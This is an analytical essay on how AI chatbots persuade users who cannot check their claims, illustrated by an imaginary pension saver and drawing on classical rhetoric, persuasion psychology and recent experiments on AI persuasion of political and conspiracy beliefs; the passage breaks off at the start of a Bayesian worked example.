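# Persuasion of Users Who Cannot Check an AI System's Claims

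## What it means to be unable to check a claim

People often ask AI chatbots about subjects they know little about, such as medicine, law, money or public policy. The answers change what they believe and sometimes what they do. Philosophers have long asked how someone who does not know a subject can respond sensibly to a speaker who knows it, or seems to. Researchers can now also study this directly by running thousands of conversations between people and AI systems and measuring how much opinions change. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether what changes people's minds is the evidence itself, the outward signs of a strong case, or trust in the speaker. They also disagree about whether this is a fair way to change anyone's mind.

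Ruth, an imaginary saver, is 47, manages a garden centre in England and has no financial training. She has £60,000 in her employer's defined contribution pension scheme, which means that she and her employer pay into a pot and her retirement income depends on how the pot grows. She asks a chatbot whether to move the money into a private fund that a friend likes. Pension Wise, the British government's pensions guidance service, tells savers that they can normally move such a pot at any time before they start drawing on it. The chatbot replies with thirty fluent claims in favour of the move, about past returns, charges, tax and choice of investments, and none of them looks silly.

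Thirty is a realistic number of claims. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems instructed to persuade made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Ruth's chatbot had no such instructions, and a real one would probably mention some drawbacks, so hers is a deliberately hard case. Cases like hers are also still rare. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) and a pensions administrator surveyed 1,690 members of British pension schemes, and 9% had used AI to look into pensions. Of those, 6% (about nine people) had changed their pension as a result, and another 52% would consider it.

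Ruth is the listener in this exchange, the person whose belief or choice the AI system influences. Persuasion is a neutral term for changing a belief, attitude or choice through communication. An argument consists of premises, the facts it starts from, and an inference, the step from those facts to a conclusion. Rational persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons that they recognise and act on as reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, but writers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, and people commonly use the word as a moral criticism.

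### What Ruth could check

She could try to check the premises, the inference, the speaker's record, and whatever the speaker left out.

The premises are the easiest to check. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that the private fund charges 0.4% a year and her present scheme 0.9%. Both figures are on the web. Kiplinger's *Before You Trust AI With Your Retirement, Take These 7 Fact-Checking Steps* advises American savers to ask which year each figure belongs to and which agency sets the rule, then to read that agency's own page. At five minutes a claim, Ruth would need two and a half hours to check what took her perhaps fifteen minutes to read. Many savers may not even open the page. Pensions Expert, a trade publication, reported that visits to MoneyHelper, a government-backed guidance site, had fallen by 10% in six months while Google was showing more AI summaries of the site's content.

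Spot checks are of limited help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model with web search to grade 466,769 claims made by AI persuaders, and the model rated 81% of them accurate. Two professional fact-checkers graded a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated closely with the model's. At that rate, about six of Ruth's thirty claims would be wrong. If she thoroughly checks five at random, there is a 30% chance that she finds no errors and is reassured. If she does find one, she still won't know which of the unchecked claims are wrong. The figure of six is only an illustration, since the graded claims came from political conversations with models available by May 2025, and accuracy varied widely between models.

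Checking the inference takes a different skill. Suppose the private fund did return 9% a year over the past decade, against 6% for Ruth's scheme. She should move only if the gap is likely to continue and the fund did not earn it by taking risks too great for someone with a single pot of savings. She can't look up either condition. If she decides to move because of the returns alone, she makes the same mistake as in an example from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a treatise on public speaking from the fourth century BC. In the example, someone concludes that a man has a fever because he is breathing fast, but he may be breathing fast for another reason.

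A listener may be able to check a claim's facts or its reasoning, but not both. A logician who had never seen a pension statement could tell Ruth that ten good years do not guarantee an eleventh, without knowing whether the ten good years happened. Ruth could confirm the ten years in a free evening and still not notice that they don't guarantee another.

Aristotle assumed an audience much like Ruth. He thought untrained listeners could not follow a long chain of reasoning and would not accept unfamiliar premises, so a speaker should keep the argument short and leave out whatever everyone knows. To show that the athlete Dorieus won a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because listeners will add for themselves that the Olympic prize is a crown. This works when the audience already knows the missing premise. An argument about pensions may depend on the unstated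 premise that leaving the scheme costs nothing, and Ruth doesn't know enough to supply that premise or to doubt it.

Instead of judging the argument, Ruth might ask whether the speaker is usually right. She could ask a human adviser about qualifications and past clients. For chatbots, she could look at published tests. Which?, the British consumer organisation, scored several AI tools on questions that included money, and she could read the results in ten minutes. But as Which? points out, the companies keep changing these tools, so an old score may not apply to the current version. Many of the answers also had neat checklists and tables, which a wrong answer can have too.

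Reports from users are not a much better record. El Issa and Renter, in *Data*, a survey report for the personal finance site NerdWallet, found that among Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 39% thought it had helped their finances and 29% thought it had hurt them. Nobody knows how either group would have done without the advice. Ruth cannot build a record of her own either, because she will not find out for about twenty years whether the transfer was a good idea.

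Even if all thirty claims are true and count in favour of moving, Ruth can still make a bad decision because of a thirty-first fact that the chatbot never mentioned. *Should I transfer my pensions?*, a guide from the British pension provider Royal London, advises savers not to leave a workplace pension unless the employer agrees to pay into the new plan, which many employers won't do. If Ruth earns £32,000 and her employer contributes 5%, losing those contributions would cost her £1,600 a year, while the lower charges would save her £300 (half a percent of £60,000). *What should I consider before transferring my pension pot?*, from The People's Pension, lists other possible losses, including built-in life insurance, a larger lump sum and the right to retire before 55.

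Burges Salmon point out that an AI system may not have the rules of a particular scheme, so the chatbot need not be hiding anything. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of how rational persuasion can do harm, in which someone follows good reasons and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

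Ruth could verify all thirty claims and still not know what question the omission should prompt, even though a phone call to her scheme could settle that question in less time than checking a handful of the premises. Some British savers in this position have to take professional advice before they act. According to Rest Less, a website for older people, this applies to anyone who wants to transfer a defined benefit pension, which promises a guaranteed income for life, if it is worth more than £30,000. Ruth's is not a defined benefit pension, so she can go ahead on the strength of the chat.

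### Belief without knowledge

Plato described a position like Ruth's in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue in which Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric. In the English text at Perseus, a digital library of classical works, Socrates argues that believing and knowing must be different, because a belief can be false but knowledge cannot. Teachers persuade their pupils and orators persuade their audiences, so there are two kinds of persuasion, one that produces knowledge and one that produces only belief. Gorgias agrees that oratory in law courts and assemblies produces only belief. Socrates reasons that an orator could not "in a short while" instruct so many people in matters so important.

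That reason is about time, and it fits Ruth well. She could learn how pensions work, but not during the conversation.

Gorgias boasts that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win. Later in the Perseus text, Socrates gets him to specify that the orator is more convincing than the doctor about health only to a crowd, because the crowd does not know medicine. So someone who does not know a subject can be more convincing than an expert to others who do not know it. He needs only some device for appearing to know the facts. Gorgias replies by asking whether it isn't "a great convenience" to match the professionals by learning this single art.

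His two medical examples have different outcomes, though. In the assembly, persuasion leaves the city with a physician who knows no medicine. At the bedside, it gets the patient to take the treatment his doctor recommended, which is presumably what he ought to do. Both audiences believe without knowing, and neither can tell from the speech alone whether that belief will serve them well.

Ruth's chatbot may be a better source than Plato's orator. The orator has no medical knowledge of his own, whereas the chatbot may have plenty of correct information about pensions and may be right about the transfer. That would be lucky for Ruth, but it would not help her find out whether the chatbot is right because, as Kiplinger warns, a wrong or incomplete answer looks exactly like a right one.

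Aristotle identified three means of persuasion. A speaker can appeal to character, by speaking in a way that makes him seem credible; to emotion, by putting listeners in a certain frame of mind; or to argument, by proving something or appearing to prove it. A chatbot could use all three in one reply to Ruth by sounding careful and impartial, dwelling on how it would feel to be poor at seventy, and setting out the returns and charges.

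Aristotle thought that a speaker's character mattered most where certainty is impossible and opinions differ, as is true of many questions about pensions. He also held that the speech itself should establish that character, whatever people thought of the speaker beforehand. Ruth can hardly look up a chatbot's record, so she has to judge it by the tone and apparent care of its reply. People disagree about how much listeners really rely on the speaker, and whether they are wrong to. But Aristotle's phrase "appearing to prove" describes much of Ruth's difficulty, because someone who can't check an inference can't tell an apparent proof from a real one.

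### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the large experiments on AI persuasion share a basic design. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with statements about a political issue, using three questions answered on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned people either to talk with an AI system arguing for a particular stance or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, then measured the same opinions again. In the 2026 experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI system, but about a neutral, non-political topic, which removes any effect of simply having a chat.

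The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end, usually adjusted for their starting opinions. For example, 2,000 savers might rate how much they agree that they should move their pension. Both groups start at an average of 40, and at the end the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 42. The effect is ten points, because the control group rose by two points without any persuasion, perhaps because the first round of questions made people think about the subject. Random assignment justifies the subtraction. With groups this large, it makes the people in each much alike in age, knowledge and stubbornness, so the persuasive conversation is the only systematic difference between the groups.

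Ten points is a large effect in this research. In the 2026 experiments, randomly chosen members of the public moved the people they tried to persuade by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. These figures are averages, so a ten-point effect could mean that every listener moved ten points, or that a fifth of them moved fifty points and the rest didn't move at all. Researchers often call the units percentage points, but they don't measure the percentage of listeners who switched sides, which has to be calculated separately. Among people who initially opposed the stance, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the type of persuader.

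The shift also shrinks over time. In the 2025 work, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later. In the 2026 follow-up, an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations. This might reassure someone worried about political opinions, but it would be less comforting to Ruth if she had signed the transfer form in the first week, before the effect had faded.

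A rise in a saver's rating does not show whether she will sign the form to move her pension. A saver whose rating rises from 20 to 30 will probably leave the pension where it is, while one whose rating rises from 45 to 55 may fill in the form, but both count as ten-point increases. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour.

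The scale records only agreement. A listener who has learned why a transfer makes sense and one who has only come to believe that it does can both answer 80. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure something more, such as whether the claims were true or whether people's answers shift just as far when the conclusion is false.

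## The view that listeners are persuaded by evidence

Perhaps the simplest explanation of why talking to an AI system changes someone's mind is that the system mentioned relevant facts and the person took them into account. An AI system can draw on information about almost any subject and pick out the facts that bear on a particular person's doubts, which few human speakers can do. On this view, a chatbot persuades people in much the same way as a well-informed friend does.

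Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this view on people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that facts would have almost no effect on them. They held that a conspiracy theory meets a need, such as certainty or feeling unique, and that believers protect it through motivated reasoning, accepting or dismissing evidence according to whether they like the conclusion. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the evidence wasn't good enough. Two people who think the government staged an attack may rely on quite different details, and a general rebuttal may not mention either person's.

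Researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each of them to describe it and give the evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence with some of them over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. The rest chatted with it about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the first experiment, belief had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 of them true.

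Costello and colleagues think the lasting effect shows that people considered the arguments, because changes of mind tend to last longer when they come from careful thought than from superficial cues. By that standard, the political effects described earlier seem to reflect less careful thought, since more than half of GPT-4o's effect was gone within a month. But people hear about politics every day, often from the other side, and that could weaken even a carefully considered opinion.

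In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objects that the needs behind these beliefs remain. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. Most participants did keep believing. In the first experiment, only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. Sutton may be right about where the beliefs come from, but eight minutes of counterevidence should not have lowered them by 12 to 17 points if they were as resistant to facts as older theories of conspiracy belief implied.

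### Comparing ways of arguing

With most conspiracy theories, nearly all the evidence is on one side. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered more ordinary disagreements. In them, 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. The plain prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and the information prompt was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Four others were to tell stories, show that similar people agree, use the techniques of parliamentary debate, or use any mixture of the methods. The last two came from research on political persuasion. In moral reframing, the speaker connects a policy to the listener's own moral values, and in deep canvassing, the speaker draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

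The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt. If people mainly wanted someone to listen to them or respect their values, those two methods would probably have done better. However, the experiment tested an AI system's attempts at them in conversations that averaged nine minutes, and a patient human canvasser might get better results with both.

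Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.76. But each round of the research compared only eight prompts, and the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be almost zero or almost perfect. The researchers estimated the slope more precisely, finding that each additional claim went with a rise of 0.30 points in persuasion, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

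At that rate, thirty claims would go with a nine-point shift. But the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that calls for facts may also make the AI sound more expert or stick more closely to the question. One of their results suggests that the number of claims explains only part of the persuasion. They trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, then used the replies it chose. With open-source models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point.

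*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew beforehand that the chatbots would argue for a candidate. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. That comparison changes the subject as well as the kind of argument. In a more direct test, chatbots barred from using facts persuaded people far less.

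Petrova's news report on both sets of political experiments, *AI can change political opinions* (2025), describes the chatbots as overwhelming people with information. People can feel overwhelmed by information without learning much from it, and neither the slope nor the election results can be used to distinguish being overwhelmed from learning.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) returned to conspiracy theories to find out which parts of the conversation mattered. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans talked with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some had a baseline conversation much like the ones from 2024, and the researchers changed one feature for the others.

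| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the baseline. Most of the altered versions had about 130 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Announcing the AI's aim, for example, might reduce the effect a little without the experiment detecting it. But the whole effect is unlikely to depend on hiding that aim or on a friendly atmosphere.

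The weak version still told people that their theory was false, and it used many more stories and metaphors. The experiment therefore compares evidence with storytelling, and doesn't show what would happen if the AI just left the evidence out. The weak version also removed both facts and reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the lost persuasion came from each. If an AI points out that a plot would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for fifty years, a listener can see why that makes the plot unlikely without looking anything up, whereas a claim about what an engineer's report found is useful to her only if it is true.

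The version with short replies fits badly with the idea that every extra claim helps. Its conversations had about 18 claims instead of 26. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the political experiments, the effect should have shrunk by about two and a half points. Costello and colleagues estimated that the effect was 2.7 points larger than the baseline effect, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The political slope may not apply to conspiracy theories. The AI may also have dropped its least useful claims when it had less room, as the evidence view would lead one to expect.

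In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the baseline conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons had about four-fifths of the baseline conversation's effect.

When the researchers combined the second experiment with the two from 2024, they found that people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. But those with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the average) still moved by 10.7 points. Another experiment, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 955 people to test whether the same arguments would work if they seemed to come from a human. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the change in belief did not depend on whether people took the AI for a machine or a person.

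A harder case for the evidence view is a conspiracy theory so new that there is little evidence against it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, a conversation with an AI model lowered belief in the theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. A third group read a list of fifteen checked facts about the event, with sources. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list lowered it by only about one point.

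If facts alone persuaded people, a list of fifteen should have had a larger effect. Defenders of the view can answer that a general list, like the old rebuttals, passes over the particular details that convinced each person. That is plausible for Kirk's killing, about which a fair amount soon came out, but after the attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. In conversations about that attempt, the AI relied less on evidence and reasoning than in those about older theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources, yet it was about as effective as in the Kirk experiment.

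"We don't know enough yet to conclude that" is a good reason to doubt a theory, even though it adds no new fact about the event. The claim that people respond to reasons fits these results better than the narrower claim that they respond to facts. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the AI's methods, and beliefs only a few days old may be easier to change by any method.

### Testing Ruth's case

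If Ruth decides to move her pension because of what the chatbot tells her about charges and returns, it may look as though it has persuaded her rationally. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, offer a definition to test this against. On their account, one person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if four things are true:

1. A causes B to adopt the attitude.
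2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it.
3. B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of the above.

Mitchell and Douglas claim only that meeting all four conditions is sufficient for rational persuasion, so something that fails one of them might still qualify. They wanted a definition that would pick out clear cases.

Ruth's case meets the first condition if she would not have changed her mind without the chat. The second is more difficult, because Mitchell and Douglas define a reason as a fact that actually counts in favour of an attitude. Someone who is told that a glass of poison is water has no reason to drink it. The private fund's lower charges are a reason for Ruth to move if they really are lower. At the error rate used earlier, about six of the chatbot's thirty claims are false, and those give her no reason to move. If even one of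 them helped to convince her, the chatbot did not persuade her by reasons alone. Even a true claim may not be a reason. For example, if the fund's 9% return was pure luck, it is not evidence about the next twenty years.

On the third condition, Ruth knows what a charge is and can see for herself why a lower one would be good for her, but she takes it on trust that this fund has lower charges. The philosophy article *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines persuasion via trust as a case in which someone believes a statement because a speaker made it. Ruth comes to believe the figure of 0.4% in this way, but she reasons from that figure to her decision herself.

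Mitchell and Douglas think that listeners can be rationally persuaded even when they rely on a speaker's word. When a known expert in meteorology forecasts rain, her forecast is itself evidence of rain, so it gives her listeners a reason to expect it. Ruth's chatbot gives her weaker evidence, because she doesn't know whether it is an expert on pensions.

A reply to their article, *Toxic online environments* (2024), shows how easily a confused listener can meet the third condition. Its example is a reader who sees scientific reasons for and against a diet and cannot judge which are stronger. She may end up siding with whoever reached her first, yet she counts as rationally persuaded under the definition because reasons changed her mind. Ruth could be in the same position, since she might have been just as impressed if she had asked the chatbot for thirty points in favour of staying.

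The fourth condition is hard to apply to AI systems, since many philosophers doubt that they have intentions. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper that adapts the definition to AI, McKenna suggests considering the intentions of whoever deploys the system. This works well for the experiments, where researchers set out to change people's minds and often told the AI to do it with facts, but less well for Ruth, because nobody at the company behind her chatbot wanted her to move her pension. McKenna allows that a company might not know which attitude is at stake, as long as it intends people to adopt some attitude for some reasons. A company that only wants its product to answer questions may not intend even that. In Mitchell and Douglas's terms, the chat would then have had the effect of persuading Ruth without being an act of persuasion.

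Even persuasion that meets all four conditions can lead to a false belief. Mitchell and Douglas give the example of a woman who knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants a man to think it is open. She truthfully mentions its usual hours, the sign in the window and that it is a weekday, and he naturally concludes that the shop is open. Leaving out the employer's contributions could mislead Ruth in the same way.

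### Real and apparent reasons

The main objection to the evidence view is that a listener who cannot check a premise recognises only an apparent reason. Ruth could have the same chat, word for word, in two situations. In the first, the private fund really does charge 0.4% a year. In the second, it charges 1.4% and the chatbot has made a mistake. She is equally convinced and signs the same form in both, although she has a real reason only in the first. A low charge can't explain why she changes her mind in the second, because the charge isn't low. Both chats contain a believable statement about charges, and the objector concludes that this is what persuades her.

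The same doubt applies to the experiments. An AI system that avoids facts also avoids false claims that look like facts, so its weaker performance doesn't show whether people had been responding to real evidence or only to apparent evidence. Nearly all the claims checked in the 2024 conspiracy experiments were true, but the participants had no fact-checker to confirm this. In the political experiments, the methods that made the AI most persuasive often made its claims less accurate. To separate the effects of real and apparent evidence, researchers would have to vary whether the claims are true while keeping them equally believable.

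The best reply is that everyone routinely reasons from apparent reasons. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a published trial relies on her belief that the trial happened as described. If someone invented the data, she had only an apparent reason, but she was still reasoning about evidence, and it would be odd to say that the journal's appearance had persuaded her. People can act on facts only through their beliefs about them, and some of those beliefs are bound to be false. If Ruth isn't reasoning in the second chat, then hardly anyone reasons about anything they haven't seen for themselves.

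McKenna similarly argues that it is not irrational for someone to become less confident in higher taxes on the rich after hearing good arguments against them from a chatbot and thinking them over, because they have updated their opinion on new evidence. McKenna accepts that listeners who can't assess the data will rely largely on how credible they find the source, but sees no general reason to trust AI systems less than people, who also lie and make mistakes.

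This reply seems right that Ruth could be thinking sensibly in both versions of the chat. But the evidence view is reassuring mainly because evidence tends to lead people towards the truth, and apparent evidence does so only if most of it is real. The doctor has some protection, because reviewers examined the trial before publication and her colleagues will notice if patients don't get better. Ruth has neither safeguard, so whether she is right to rely on the chatbot depends on how accurate it is about pensions and whether she has good grounds for thinking it accurate. Knowing that chatbots are no less reliable than people in general doesn't help her much, because she could ring her pension scheme instead.

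## The view that listeners respond to signs of a strong case

Ruth may have concluded that the case for moving her pension was strong because the chatbot made thirty claims, wrote them well and sounded sure of itself, without weighing any of the claims. Features like these are cues, which listeners take as signs of a strong case without assessing it. Even a message made up entirely of arguments can work as a cue, so the finding that AI systems persuade best with facts and evidence doesn't prove that listeners assess them.

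In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) give the example of an advertisement that lists twenty reasons why a brand of cigarettes is best. Smokers over fifty may read the list for information about tar and health. Teenagers who don't smoke may briefly think a little better of the brand just because there seem to be so many reasons in its favour.

### Two theories of persuasion

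Petty and Cacioppo wanted to explain why the same feature of a message, such as an expert speaker, increased persuasion in some experiments but had no effect or reduced it in others. Their theory, the elaboration likelihood model, starts from elaboration, which is how much people think about a message's arguments in light of what they already know. People who elaborate a lot take the central route to persuasion, where the quality of the arguments matters most, while those who elaborate little take the peripheral route, where cues such as the speaker's expertise matter most. Elaboration can also fall anywhere between these extremes.

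Which route someone takes depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the subject affects them personally. Their ability depends on factors such as how much they know, how clear the message is and whether anything is distracting them. The central route requires both, so someone like Ruth, who cares a great deal but knows too little, may have to rely on cues. The model also predicts that opinions based on cues will fade sooner and affect behaviour less than those based on careful thought, an idea Costello and colleagues relied on.

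People who rely on cues may still be thinking hard. Petty and Cacioppo compare them to a student who hasn't revised for a multiple-choice exam. He may puzzle over every option, but he has to choose by rules such as "the first answer is seldom right", which come from his experience of exams rather than knowledge of the subject. Ruth could likewise spend an hour on the chatbot's reply and still judge it by how good advice usually looks.

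Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people work through the arguments, while in heuristic processing they apply a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right. A rule of thumb saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expects people to be more likely to work through the arguments when it is important to get the answer right.

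This became the heuristic-systematic model, which differs from Petty and Cacioppo's in two ways that affect Ruth. Their peripheral route includes influences that involve no reasoning, such as pleasant music, whereas a heuristic is a learned rule. In later versions of Chaiken's theory, people can also use both kinds of processing at once, so Ruth could study the figures on charges and still be swayed by the length of the list. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues lose influence as people examine the arguments more closely.

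Chaiken's 1980 paper is mostly about how much people care. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, extended the theory to how much people know. They reasoned that people who can recall few facts about a subject will struggle to judge whether an argument about it is valid. Such people should respond less to the quality of the arguments and more to something easy to see, such as how long the arguments are.

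### Experiments on number and length

In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments can be a cue. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), a Japanese summary, describes the design. Participants read either three or nine arguments for introducing a graduation exam, and the arguments were either strong or weak. The researchers had chosen the strong and weak arguments in a preliminary study and matched them on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand. They told some participants that the exam would start the following year and others that it would start in ten years, when it could hardly affect them. Everyone then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

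Among people who thought the exam was ten years away, nine arguments persuaded more than three, and it made little difference whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among those who thought it was coming next year, number alone did not matter, and extra arguments increased persuasion if they were strong but reduced it if they were weak.

That experiment varied how much people cared, and its subject was one that any student understands. Ruth cares a lot and knows little, so Wood and colleagues' experiment is closer to her case. They asked 120 students to list facts they believed about preserving the environment and things they had done about it, and measured their knowledge by the length of the lists. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. The strong arguments cited sources like the *Wall Street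 Journal*, and the weak ones relied on people like a friend's father who was on the board of a car company. Each argument also had a short version and a long one, which gave essentially the same information in about twice as many words.

The least knowledgeable third of the students moved further after the long messages. On a 15-point scale where higher numbers meant less support for preservation, they averaged about 5.4 after a long message and 3.9 after a short one. Length made almost no difference to the most knowledgeable third, who moved about a point further after strong arguments than after weak ones. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The effect of length was statistically significant within the least knowledgeable third, but the difference in that effect across the three groups was not.

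Another of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. When Wood and colleagues asked students to rate the messages' validity, those with low knowledge gave the strong ones about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4, much as the other students did. So they could see that a newspaper was a better source than a friend's father. But their opinions didn't move further after the strong arguments, and if anything moved slightly further after the weak ones.

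Other experiments on the number of arguments had conflicting results. Chaiken had students read two or six arguments for a position, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night, from a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their views more after six arguments, whether or not they had reason to like the speaker. Students who expected to discuss something else should have relied more on cues, and they did change their views more if he had praised undergraduates, but the number of arguments made no difference to them. Perhaps the administrator's rudeness was more noticeable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three, this time giving some students a stake by letting them vote on their final exam questions, and found no significant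 overall effect of either number or involvement.

A stake in the outcome may also make uninformed people more careful. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports two experiments in which strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones among people whom the outcome would affect. In the first, this was true only of people who said they knew little about the topic. The second manipulated how knowledgeable people were and had the same result. That is mildly encouraging for Ruth, who has good reason to be careful. But the weak arguments in such experiments are usually bad enough for an outsider to notice, and none of her chatbot's claims looks that bad.

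These older experiments are stronger evidence that uninformed people use cues than that they count arguments. The AI experiments don't settle whether people count arguments either. In the political experiments, conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive, but that could happen for two reasons. Pozharliev (2025), writing about companies' social media posts in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, notes that additional arguments may give people more to consider or may trigger the rule "the more arguments, the better".

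The conspiracy experiments count against the simplest versions of the cue view. If listeners judged replies by length, short replies should have been less persuasive than long ones, but they worked about as well. Fluency alone cannot explain most of the persuasion either, since the AI system that avoided evidence and reasoning was presumably just as fluent but was much less persuasive. The appearance of evidence could still explain most of the persuasion.

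### Problems with the theories

In Petty and Cacioppo's research, a strong argument is one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people are asked to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) cites an objection to this from the persuasion researcher O'Keefe. If argument strength made no difference to people who were thinking hard, researchers could decide that their strong arguments hadn't been strong, so they would not conclude that Petty and Cacioppo's model was wrong.

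Under this definition, a false statement about charges is also a strong argument if people like Ruth, who can't check it, think well of it. People who take the central route adopt whatever view seems right after careful thought, given what they already know, and Petty and Cacioppo accept that this view may be false. So even if the experiments showed that Ruth had taken the central route, they would not show that she had responded to good evidence.

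The definition may also combine strength with valence, or how positive an argument's content is. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the usual strong and weak arguments differ in both. An argument that a new exam will raise graduates' salaries might persuade students because the evidence for it is good or because they want higher salaries. Thirty claims about a comfortable retirement are ambiguous in the same way.

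Some researchers doubt that people choose between attending to arguments and attending to cues. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a model from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people's mental capacity expands with the demands on it, which would let them attend to both. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, found that people do use both. They showed 232 professionals fictional emails in which one employee advised another, and asked before and after how likely the second was to take the advice. Statistics raised the estimate by about 19 points more than personal opinions did, and a reliable adviser raised it by about 21 points more than an unreliable one. However, the participants were predicting how somebody else would react, and might have weighed arguments and cues less evenly if the advice had been for them.

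Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that cues and arguments persuade people by the same process, because both serve as evidence for a conclusion. "An expert recommends it" is a premise, just as "it has low charges" is. If they are right, we can ask how good the evidence from a cue is, and when the cue is the number of claims, we can work out the answer.

### What thirty claims are worth

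Suppose Ruth starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she should move her pension, or odds of 1 to 1. She treats each claim in favour as weak evidence that she would be 1.2 times as likely to hear if moving were right as if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in response to evidence, she should multiply the odds by 1.2 for each claim. After *n* claims the odds are 1.2ⁿ to 1, and her degree of belief is 1.2ⁿ ÷ (1 + 1.2ⁿ).

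| Claims heard | Odds that moving is right | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
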